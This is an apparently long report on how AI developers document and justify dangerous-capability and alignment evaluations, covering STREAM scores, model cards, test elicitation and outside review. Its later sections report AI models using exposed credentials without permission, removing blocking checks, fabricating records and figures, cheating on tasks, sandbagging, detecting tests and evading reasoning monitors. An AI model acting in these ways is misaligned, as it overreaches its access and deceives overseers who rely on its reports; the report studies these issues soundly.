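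Google left out human scores, which greatly limited what readers could conclude from its results. Its chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who had to pick every correct statement while the model had to pick only one. Google could have added the published scores, with that warning, in a few lines.

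### Sample questions and testing conditions

None of the three developers met even the minimum for seven of the items. The gaps in two of these, sample questions and full elicitation conditions, make a score especially hard to interpret.

Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them. Readers cannot tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, or whether a good answer was a short summary or a detailed procedure. Questions that ask for facts or a summary might be answerable from an encyclopedia, while answers that require a plan or a detailed procedure could come close to what an attacker needs. With only 33 questions, each is worth about 3 percentage points, and a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

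A sample question would show readers much of what a test requires. STREAM lets developers black out dangerous parts, and OpenAI published redacted examples in a 2024 study of biological threats. The redacted example by McCaslin and colleagues leaves out the name of the pathogen and the genetic changes, but readers can still see that the model has to write a long laboratory procedure with safety steps and a way to check the result. The developer should also state whether the sample is typical, because an unusually hard question would make the whole test look more demanding than it is.

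The three model reports gave some basic information about elicitation, but not enough for readers to judge how hard the testers had tried. To get full marks, a developer has to describe how it designed its prompts, with examples if possible. It must also state the limits on answer length or computing time, and the settings that control how much the model's answers vary. If it retrained the model for the test, it should describe the data it used, because "custom fine-tuning" alone might mean anything from an afternoon's work to a serious attempt to bring out dangerous skills.

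These choices can affect scores as much as the model itself does. McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, could raise its scores to match those of significantly larger models.

#### Reading o3's virology score

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as o1. It disclosed that the model had to choose a single answer to each question and gave human scores for comparison. Readers could conclude that o3 picked the right answer more often than not when shown the options.

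Readers could not conclude that o3 knew no more virology than o1, because the easier format may have hidden the gap that appeared when SecureBio made the models select every correct statement. OpenAI named the format but did not warn readers that it could hide a gap. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the o3 report came out. But in the same report, OpenAI clearly explained why it changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open questions, and it could have included a similar explanation here.

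Comparing the 59% with later scores is also risky, because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. The result is reasonable evidence of what o3 could do at a minimum, but weak evidence of its limits, because without full elicitation details readers cannot tell how much higher o3 might have scored with better prompts or more computing time.

### Reasons for withholding detail

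Publishing everything about a test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons would be irresponsible. A full question and answer might give an attacker part of a recipe, and a description of how testers got around the model's refusals could help others do the same. STREAM lets developers withhold such details without losing marks if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then confirms the relevant facts in the model report. For example, that body could confirm that the testers used strong methods without revealing the methods.

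Several developers already share details privately with such institutes, so this need not take much extra work. The confirmation is useful only if the outside body has the expertise and time to check what it receives, and is free to criticise it publicly. Even then, other researchers have to trust the outside body's account.

Published questions may end up in training data, which is a good reason to keep most of a test private. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single sample question carries much less risk and still gives readers a far better idea of what the test measures.

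Trade secrets are another concern, since elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, add that detailed documentation can expose a company's training methods and data sources. They also note that documentation takes staff and time, which companies rushing to release a model may prefer to spend on the product. Confidential disclosure helps protect trade secrets but doesn't reduce the work. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work by providing a three-page template, and found that a few sentences are enough for many items.

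These arguments justify withholding some prompts and most questions, but not the number of questions, the margin of error or expert scores already available in a published paper. Much of what Reed and colleagues found missing was information like this, which would be harmless to disclose.

### Documentation beyond biology

Model documentation also lacks a common structure. Mamirov and colleagues read documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A person can usually work out that two headings mean the same thing, but the variety makes it hard to compare many models automatically.

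They then scored the documentation of 50 models. Their software searched the web for information on each topic, and three language models judged whether it was detailed, superficial or absent, with the majority deciding. The weights favour safety:

| Part of the documentation | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation, such as jailbreaks, deception and false statements | 25% |
| Critical risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and child safety | 20% |
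| Model details | 15% |
| Training data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% |

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. xAI's result looks odd beside the D- that it later received from the Future of Life Institute for Risk Assessment. Part of the explanation is that Mamirov and colleagues measured whether a company had documented a topic, and the institute's reviewers judged how well it had assessed the risks. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together also make up only 5% of the score, so a company could publish nothing about them and still reach 95%.

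The 50 models lost the most points on deception, 148 out of a possible 200 (four per model). They lost 124 on false statements and 116 on child safety. Some of these losses may be less serious than they look, because some of the models were vision models, for which a test of deception may make little sense.

According to Mamirov and colleagues, the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index relied on information that developers supplied directly, which gives depth but depends on their cooperation. They argue that transparency in practice depends on what outsiders can find and check for themselves. The index's average score fell in the 2025 edition, but it measures company openness in general, so the fall is only indirect evidence about how developers report their tests.

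#### Two proposals with similar names

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposed a short summary card for each model in *EvalCards*. The card lists each ability with its benchmark, score, scoring method and style of prompt, and has separate space for safety tests and outside risk assessments. They also want developers to publish a procedure for challenging a claim, with a named team and a deadline for replies. STREAM does not require such a procedure.

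Researchers tried to fill in a card describing the safety evaluations of three models and often could not. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found a single safety score averaged over six sets of questions, which could have hidden a bad result on one risk. Alibaba Cloud wrote that it had trained Qwen3 on 119 languages but did not make clear which ones it had tested. For Gemini Flash 2.0, Google mentioned a review by its safety committee in a blog post but gave no concrete findings.

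*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working tool that collects published results and marks what is missing. By June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. The limit on answer length was missing in 95.6% of cases. For tests of AI agents, the plan for the evaluation and its limits were always missing.

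In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic test settings, while the developers supplied none. However, the tool used for this comparison draws on structured databases, so it may miss settings that a developer explains only in the text of a long report.

The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the tool checks for, or three fields out of 28. The figure is low mostly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a standard description. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for documentation and the rest scored 11%.

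When several organisations reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. GPT-5's score on a mathematics benchmark, for example, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Different settings probably explain many of these gaps, but some may be errors in the tool. Reuel and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the tool had identified the right benchmark in only 77.4% of cases. They acknowledge that confusing two benchmarks could create false disagreements.

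### Complete reports of poor tests

Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only how much the developers have written down. Their tool therefore shows gaps in documentation but gives no letter grades or pass marks. They admit that they cannot fully prevent this misreading.

STREAM has the same limit because it scores how fully developers describe their tests, not how good the tests are. A developer that tested a model on 30 easy biology questions and described every detail could earn full marks and outscore one that ran an excellent trial but described it badly. The scores from Reed and colleagues therefore do not show whether OpenAI tested o3 better than Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

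Even careful documentation would not reveal some faults in a test. An accurate description of the questions, marking and baseline of OpenAI's retired protein test could still have missed the variable name that gave away a clue. Good reporting makes it possible to find many other faults, such as a weak baseline or a test too small to support the conclusion, but a qualified person still has to look for them.

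### Model reports in 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and OpenAI's later reports partly support this. OpenAI described the experts used for several baselines, chose in advance one trigger for further investigation, and showed the effect of counting refusals as correct, all details of the kind STREAM calls for.

Other developers' reports still have some of the old gaps. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on an earlier report for details, which breaks STREAM's rule that the evidence should be in one place. xAI's model card for Grok 4.6 omits the thresholds it used to reach its conclusion. There is no clear sign that any developer has adopted STREAM as the format for its model reports.

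OpenAI has kept some tests in use long enough for readers to follow the results over time. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes the open version of ProtocolQA that the company had used for o3 more than a year earlier. Readers can compare such scores if the questions, marking and elicitation have stayed the same, or if OpenAI explains what has changed. OpenAI's July report on GPT-5.6 has a change log, which addresses a complaint by Mamirov and colleagues that developers rarely track updates to their documentation.

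Outside testers now publish some of the test conditions that developers leave out. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI's filters for biological risk were off during the tests, so readers know the filters did not lower the scores. It also identifies the version that best represented the launch model. SecureBio plans to keep publishing such reports separately from developers when it considers this necessary for transparency. Under STREAM's rules, a developer would get credit for these details only if it repeated them in its own model report.

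## Whether the published results support the safety conclusions

A developer can describe a test in full and still draw a conclusion that the result does not support. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the two websites that tracked companies' safety claims, argued in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often published strong results and then declared their models safe without explaining how both could be true (*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, AI Lab Watch).

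### How a low score can rule out a danger

Developers who argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability usually test it on a task easier than causing the actual harm, so that any model capable of the harm could also do the task. If the model fails, they can rule out the danger. Anthropic reasoned this way about some of its hacking puzzles, arguing that a model that could not solve them was unlikely to run attacks by itself or give experts much help.

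Stein-Perlman's criticism implies that this reasoning works only if the developer says what score would have counted as dangerous and shows that the test brought out the model's full ability. The result rules out the danger only if the measured score, plus the amount by which the testers underestimated the model, is below the lowest score that a dangerous model would get. Readers cannot check this if the developer leaves out that threshold, and they also need a rough idea of the underestimate unless the measured score is very low.

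If a model scores above *m*, the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe, although the score does not prove that the model is dangerous.

### Strong scores and reassuring verdicts

OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold for biology, while warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 scored so high on one that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point at which it can no longer be used to distinguish between models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI did not say what result would have put the model at High.

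The four scores by themselves are evidence against OpenAI's verdict. OpenAI could have defended the verdict by arguing that expert-level answers may be of little use to a beginner, but it would have had to make that argument explicitly and offer some evidence about beginners.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this field because it did not "consistently or completely" help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. Google based this judgement on open-ended red-teaming but published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. AI Lab Watch could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it was stronger. This distinction matters because Reed and colleagues later found that the model beat published expert scores on three of the six tests.

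Anthropic could not rule out dangerous biological abilities in Claude Opus 4, but it did rule them out for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable, but this proves little because both models could be above the threshold. When Anthropic assessed the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it called one of its biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. The Claude 4 report listed results on that test as below the threshold and did not mention the earlier warning.

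The cybersecurity conclusions had similar gaps. OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional hacking puzzles, although its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them and OpenAI gave no pass mark. Anthropic treated attacks on simulated networks as a key indicator but reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of the three tests. Stein-Perlman objected less to Google's cyber results, which he thought were low enough to suggest that the models were safe, but he still wanted to know Google's thresholds.

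### Low scores from weak testing

Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet illustrates the second condition. Anthropic concluded that the model could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Part of the evidence was the model's score on a subset of RE-Bench, the AI research problems that Google also used. Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor, which Stein-Perlman calls Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the predecessor on the same subset. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the predecessor was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

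His other examples have equally large gaps:

| Test | Developer's first result | Later or outside result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench subset, Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | A different tester |
| Google DeepMind's only AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Several attempts instead of one |
| One set of Meta's cyber tests | 5% | 100% | Tools, and room to reason before answering |

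Meta concluded from low test scores that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had given it no good reason to think so. In a later version of the tests, Meta listed the lack of tools and reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method.

The number of attempts matters because developers can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds far more often. For this reason, Anthropic had planned to let models try each task ten times and count any success, but it later reported single attempts on a well-known software engineering test.

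Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, since outsiders see too little of the developers' methods to study them systematically. The examples show that serious under-elicitation happened at several leading companies, but they are weaker evidence for his broader claim that reported abilities are generally well below the true ones.

### Replies and later practice

Anthropic had partly addressed the RE-Bench gap in its report, saying that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman found this inadequate because Anthropic did not say how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation. He admitted that METR's way of reporting the results was complicated and that he had not looked into it. He also acknowledged that someone at Anthropic whom he considered reasonable disagreed with him about single attempts.

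If Anthropic had underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the same 0.30 as its predecessor, the model's corrected score would have been 0.54, still well below 1.0, which very roughly corresponds to a human expert on this test. Anthropic may therefore have been right about the model, but it had not shown how far the model was from expert level. That margin should be monitored, because a better tester could cut it by a third.

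Those models are now outdated, and the companies' arguments have improved in some areas. In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic now treat their leading models as able to help with known weapons and rely on safeguards, so they no longer have to argue that models with expert-level scores fall below the lower threshold. They still have to make that kind of argument at the upper thresholds, which both say their models have not reached.

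The clearest improvement is in cybersecurity. In its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it rated the models below Critical because, in testing, they could find flaws and build pieces of attacks but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. Readers could see which missing ability the rating depended on, and later tests could check for it. Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical after it built working attacks on well-defended targets in testing.

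OpenAI also began to show how GPT-5.6's scores changed with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem, instead of reporting a single score. This helps readers judge the elicitation because they can see whether performance has levelled off. If scores are still rising at the highest setting, an attacker with a bigger budget might get more out of the model than the testers did.

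### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Task tests can also lose their value even when developers run them well. When Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7 below its threshold for automating AI research, it treated such tests only as context and relied on the capability trend and its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement.

Research tasks in a test are usually short and well defined, and a program can mark the result. A senior researcher also has to decide which problems are worth months of work, notice when a result is misleading and abandon projects that are going nowhere. When models failed the short tasks, testers could infer that they would fail at the whole job. Once models pass them, testers can't tell from the results whether the models could do the rest of the job, and tasks long enough to cover it would take a great deal of time and money.

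Anthropic instead looks for faster progress, the effect that automated research should have. It plots a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, against time and compares the recent slope with the earlier one. Anthropic was looking for the slope to double. This satisfies one of Stein-Perlman's conditions, since readers know roughly what result would have crossed the threshold.

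When the measurement depends on few models, a small error in one score could decide whether a model counts as having crossed the threshold. Suppose an index had been rising by 8 points a year, and a new model scores 8 points above one released six months earlier. That is a rate of 16 points a year, double the old trend. If the new score is off by up to 2 points in either direction, the rate is between 12 and 20 points a year, or 1.5 to 2.5 times the old trend.

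Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the capabilities index published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, but by November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 was level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the change in Anthropic's trend line might partly reflect the company catching up in resources and shifting its focus. More computing power would steepen the line, and so would training harder for the skills the index covers.

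The warning from a trend also comes late, because a new model's score reflects the research that went into it, much of which staff did with older models. If Opus 4.7 had been able to speed up research dramatically, the effect would have appeared mainly in its successors' scores. The trend is therefore better suited to showing that automation has already changed the pace of progress than to predicting what a model about to be released will do.

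The officer's judgement helps with this delay, because Anthropic's staff use a new model in their own work and can see where it fails. But outsiders cannot repeat the judgement, and it comes from an executive of a company that wants to release the model. It would be more convincing if Anthropic published beforehand what evidence would change the officer's verdict. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Zvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company had classified the model correctly, but that its process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

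Outsiders have since examined some of this evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic assessment of risks from automated research and development in the first half of the year. On 22 September, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5's autonomous abilities.

### OpenAI's changing set of research tasks

OpenAI continued to base its argument mainly on task tests, which it replaced as models improved. For GPT-5.2, the tests covered contributions to OpenAI's own code, machine-learning competitions, the replication of research papers and questions about obstacles in its own research. By GPT-5.5, they also included real bugs from its research experiments. OpenAI placed both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra below its High threshold.

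OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level for AI self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public, but the card's wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier.

OpenAI divided the tests for this decision into two stages. In the first, the model had to find the cause of failed research experiments from their code and logs, and to write small programs that run faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version. In the second, it had to cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and compete on a revised set of machine-learning problems. Zvi was struck by a very large jump on the training-time task. He thought the tests did not give a full picture by themselves but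 were good enough when combined with what staff had learned from using the model.

The same report contains a useful check on Anthropic's approach. OpenAI calculated its own version of the capabilities index for both models and found only a small gap, although other tests showed substantial differences and only one model reached the High classification. A developer using only the index could have missed a difference that OpenAI considered important enough to classify the models differently. Tasks seem to detect a jump in particular research skills sooner, while an index depends less on whether one set of tasks was well chosen.

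A finding that a model has reached a threshold is also easier to defend than a finding that it has not. If the tests understate GPT-6.2 Astra's ability, the verdict of High still stands. The same error could overturn OpenAI's verdict on Sol or Anthropic's on Opus 4.7, so those verdicts require more evidence about elicitation.

### Why good behaviour is harder to prove

In an alignment assessment, testers look for behaviour that the developer does not want, such as deceiving users, ignoring restrictions or sabotaging work. A good result means that they found none in a small sample of the situations the model will meet. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent scenarios, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 failures in a million tasks. This calculation assumes that the scenarios resemble real use and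 that the model treats them as real.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, argued in 2026 that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim. Developers have conceded part of this. OpenAI, in its research on how models reason about their situation, cites a Redwood result on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a result on o3 as cases where models' awareness of being tested had already affected the results of alignment tests.

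A developer that finds bad behaviour in a test usually trains the model to stop. The model may learn to behave well in general, or only in situations that resemble the test. Either would improve its score on the same test, so developers cannot tell from a better score whether training is suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. METR recommends that they examine this possibility.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives direct evidence that pre-release tests miss some failures. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures. A persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted during a long task than during a test that lasts a few minutes.

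OpenAI disclosed other incidents when it introduced a framework for reporting misalignment. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that in one case, a model answering questions about earnings in a California county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up. OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

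In February and March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using unredacted text that Anthropic provided. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve the report in some places. The review is good evidence that Anthropic described its results accurately, but weaker evidence that those results predict the model's behaviour outside the tests, because a clearly described test may still be unrealistic.

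As a second line of argument, METR recommends assessing whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. If they could not, the developer depends less on having judged the model's intentions correctly. However, a model that understands the monitoring better than its developer realises may find a gap in it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published around the start of December 2026, describes a combination of fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in training and real use, and "auditor" agents that use a large computing budget to search for misbehaviour. The auditors change the task, watch what the model does and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost ones.

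Real use provides scenarios that testers don't have to invent, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. Monitors can miss misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action also prevent staff from seeing what the model would have done next. Observations from OpenAI researchers' own work may not apply to customers with different tasks. OpenAI wants to make auditing a core source of evidence for its safety arguments, but an audit that finds no problem, like any other clean result, may have missed one.

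### What models think a test is for

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found one important case in which a model that recognised a test behaved worse in it, contrary to what many people expect. The two OpenAI researchers studied Respecting Warnings, a test the company had also used for GPT-6 Astra. In the test, an agent meets a warning during a long task and has to decide whether to heed it. They compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

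Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The models' beliefs about what the testers wanted seem to explain the results. Overall, the models heeded the warning in 46.1% of attempts. They did so in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, a model may mistake the warning for a planted instruction and ignore it.

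These figures are only correlations, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Stating that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This makes a causal effect much more likely, although they tested only six models and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

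The direction of the error depends on the test. A model may look safer than it is if the test's purpose is obvious, because it may give the answer the testers hope for, but it may look less safe if it misreads the purpose. OpenAI found that models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test may rank models correctly even when its absolute rates are wrong.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment suggesting that a model may behave better when told it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task with a tempting shortcut, but only 7% of the time when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

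Despite the apparent conflict, this result may be compatible with the OpenAI study, in which a bare mention of evaluation had no significant effect, because the line added here also hinted that the agent's behavior was under scrutiny. The author calls the findings very tentative after a couple of days' work and changed the original title, which had described the model as "very, very paranoid". A drop of that size would matter a great deal if it held up in larger tests, because a developer's official alignment tests could contain similar hints.

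The problem extends beyond American companies. The firm Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is evaluating them, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It has built more realistic scenarios from real internal transcripts, but it does not consider this enough and intends to keep other lines of argument alongside behavioural tests. OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, and that even a replay of a real conversation can be recognisable as a test if a simulated tool returns something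 inconsistent.

GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi interprets equal scores under those conditions as a setback, but they could also mean that little has changed. The scores alone don't show which interpretation is right.

#### Doubts about the capability scores

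Evaluation awareness also affects capability evidence. According to Anthropic's risk report, as Business Standard describes it, a misaligned model might deliberately perform badly to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. In the earlier inequality, *e* would then include ability the model was hiding, which better tools or more attempts might not reveal.

The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it is to detect a change in a model's capabilities. On OpenAI's tests for the High threshold, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, and it made only small net progress on the tests for Critical. But Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

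Zvi's best guess is that the model sensed it was being tested and held back. That would explain why a model with better general abilities barely improved, and he sees possible signs of such behavior in the SecureBio results and in some work for the UK AI Security Institute. A less worrying explanation is that the testers measured different skills and the model improved in only some of them. Developers could help distinguish these explanations by repeating the biology tests with different stated purposes, as Hsu and Arnesen did for warnings. A large change in the score would be strong evidence that the model's beliefs about the test affected its answers, though a stable score would not rule out deliberate underperformance.

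## Outside testing and independent review

Outside testing can settle some doubts about a developer's own tests, but readers need to know who the testers were, what the developer let them see and who paid them. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, looked for this information in 20 evaluation reports on leading models, dated October 2023 to February 2025, and found much of it missing. Developers wrote 13 of the reports, and METR, Apollo Research and government institutes wrote the other seven.

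The researchers gave each report 0, 1 or 2 on nine items, where 1 meant minimal information and 2 meant comprehensive information:

| What the report should explain | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| How the testers carried it out | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of method | 1.10 |
| Review and communication of the results | 1.10 |
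| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the evaluation | 0.56 |
| The testers' access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, including how the testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Only seven reports gave any information about the testers' access to the model, computing resources or time, and none gave enough for full marks. Three gave information about conflicts of interest, contracts or how testers were chosen, but mostly for the people who set the human baselines rather than those who ran the evaluation. All seven reports by outside organisations scored zero for integrity, so developers were not the only ones who omitted this information.

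Twelve reports described the testers' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations. No report stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model. Only six reports mentioned any form of review. The score for review still looks fairly good, partly because it also covers summaries, definitions and contact details.

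As with STREAM, the scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report can earn full marks for review by stating that nobody reviewed the work and explaining why. The three-point scale is coarse, and most of the models are now old.

These omissions rarely broke a rule. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found only two, neither of them a company policy, that required or recommended disclosing the testers' access. The ten experts they interviewed said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation and past work. That may be enough in a field where people know one another, but outsiders have little basis for judging an evaluator.

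### Testing a model and checking the developer's work

External testing and independent review answer different questions. The UK AI Security Institute did external testing of Claude Opus 4.7 before Anthropic released it. The institute had the model attack a simulated corporate network. It also tested an unreleased version for signs of misalignment, with full access to the model's written reasoning. METR did an independent review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, checking the company's own evidence.

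A developer can have extensive outside testing but no independent review, or the reverse. Outside tests may all go well without revealing that the developer misread one of its own results. A reviewer with access to the developer's records could find that mistake, but might miss a danger that the developer had not tested for.

The Future of Life Institute looked for reviews that verify a developer's dangerous capability evaluations and judge both their quality and the company's interpretation of them. It found no mention of such a review for any of the nine models in its index. In its summary, it wrote slightly more cautiously that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review.

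One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". This seems too harsh, because METR had already published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in October 2025 and in March and May 2026. However, the index's sheet concerned Opus 4.7, while METR's reviews covered sabotage and automated research in other documents. The institute's finding still holds for the biology and cybersecurity tests behind Anthropic's verdicts on Opus 4.7, because none of METR's reviews examined them.

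### What developers disclose about outside testers

The table combines the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire with what they published:

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers named | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
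| Payment | Offered to all, though some decline | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Version or access | Early versions and launch candidates; at most, a helpful-only model without filters | Model without the filters relevant to the tester's field | Pre-release versions | At most, a helpful-only model without filters |
| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
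| Publication of pre-release findings | Needs OpenAI's approval | Google publishes its own summary | Allowed after Anthropic's review and possible redaction | Not disclosed |
| Finished before broad internal use? | No | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes |

Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The institute found no public mention of any by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and xAI's model card did not specify any.

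The long list for Meta includes Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design, which helped assess biological threats. Their work included planning experiments and interpreting results as well as testing. Such help can improve an assessment, but an adviser who helped design a test is not an independent judge of it.

#### Payment and dependence

OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on a tester's findings, and Google DeepMind says it has measures to ensure the same. Google also checks its testers for governance and commercial ties. These rules prevent the most direct conflict of interest, in which a tester earns more for a favourable result, but testers still have an interest in being hired again.

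OpenAI gave unusually informative answers about its ties to outside testers. It said that CAISI, the UK institute and METR have no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. It left Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio off both lists, but listed them as having no governance ties. These three produced much of the outside evidence on GPT-5.5 that OpenAI published. Nothing suggests that they softened their findings, but the omissions are relevant when weighing a reassuring result from them.

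A tester that refuses payment can still depend on the developers whose models it evaluates. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could withdraw that access.

#### Freedom to publish

Outside testers don't need OpenAI's permission to publish independent tests of its released model. A confidentiality agreement covers results from before the release, and OpenAI makes the final decision about what appears in its system card. Before publication, it shows testers its summaries of their work so they can check the facts. OpenAI also pointed to an earlier report in which METR said that the company's review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone.

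Outside testers are free to test the released model, but those who had a helpful-only version before release usually can't repeat their work on the public version, because its refusals and filters interfere. The company therefore has the most control over the results that are most informative about dangerous abilities.

Google DeepMind publishes high-level summaries of its outside testers' findings and decides what goes into those summaries. It discloses that outsiders tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in four risk areas, but gives readers few details to judge the work.

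#### Rewards for finding flaws

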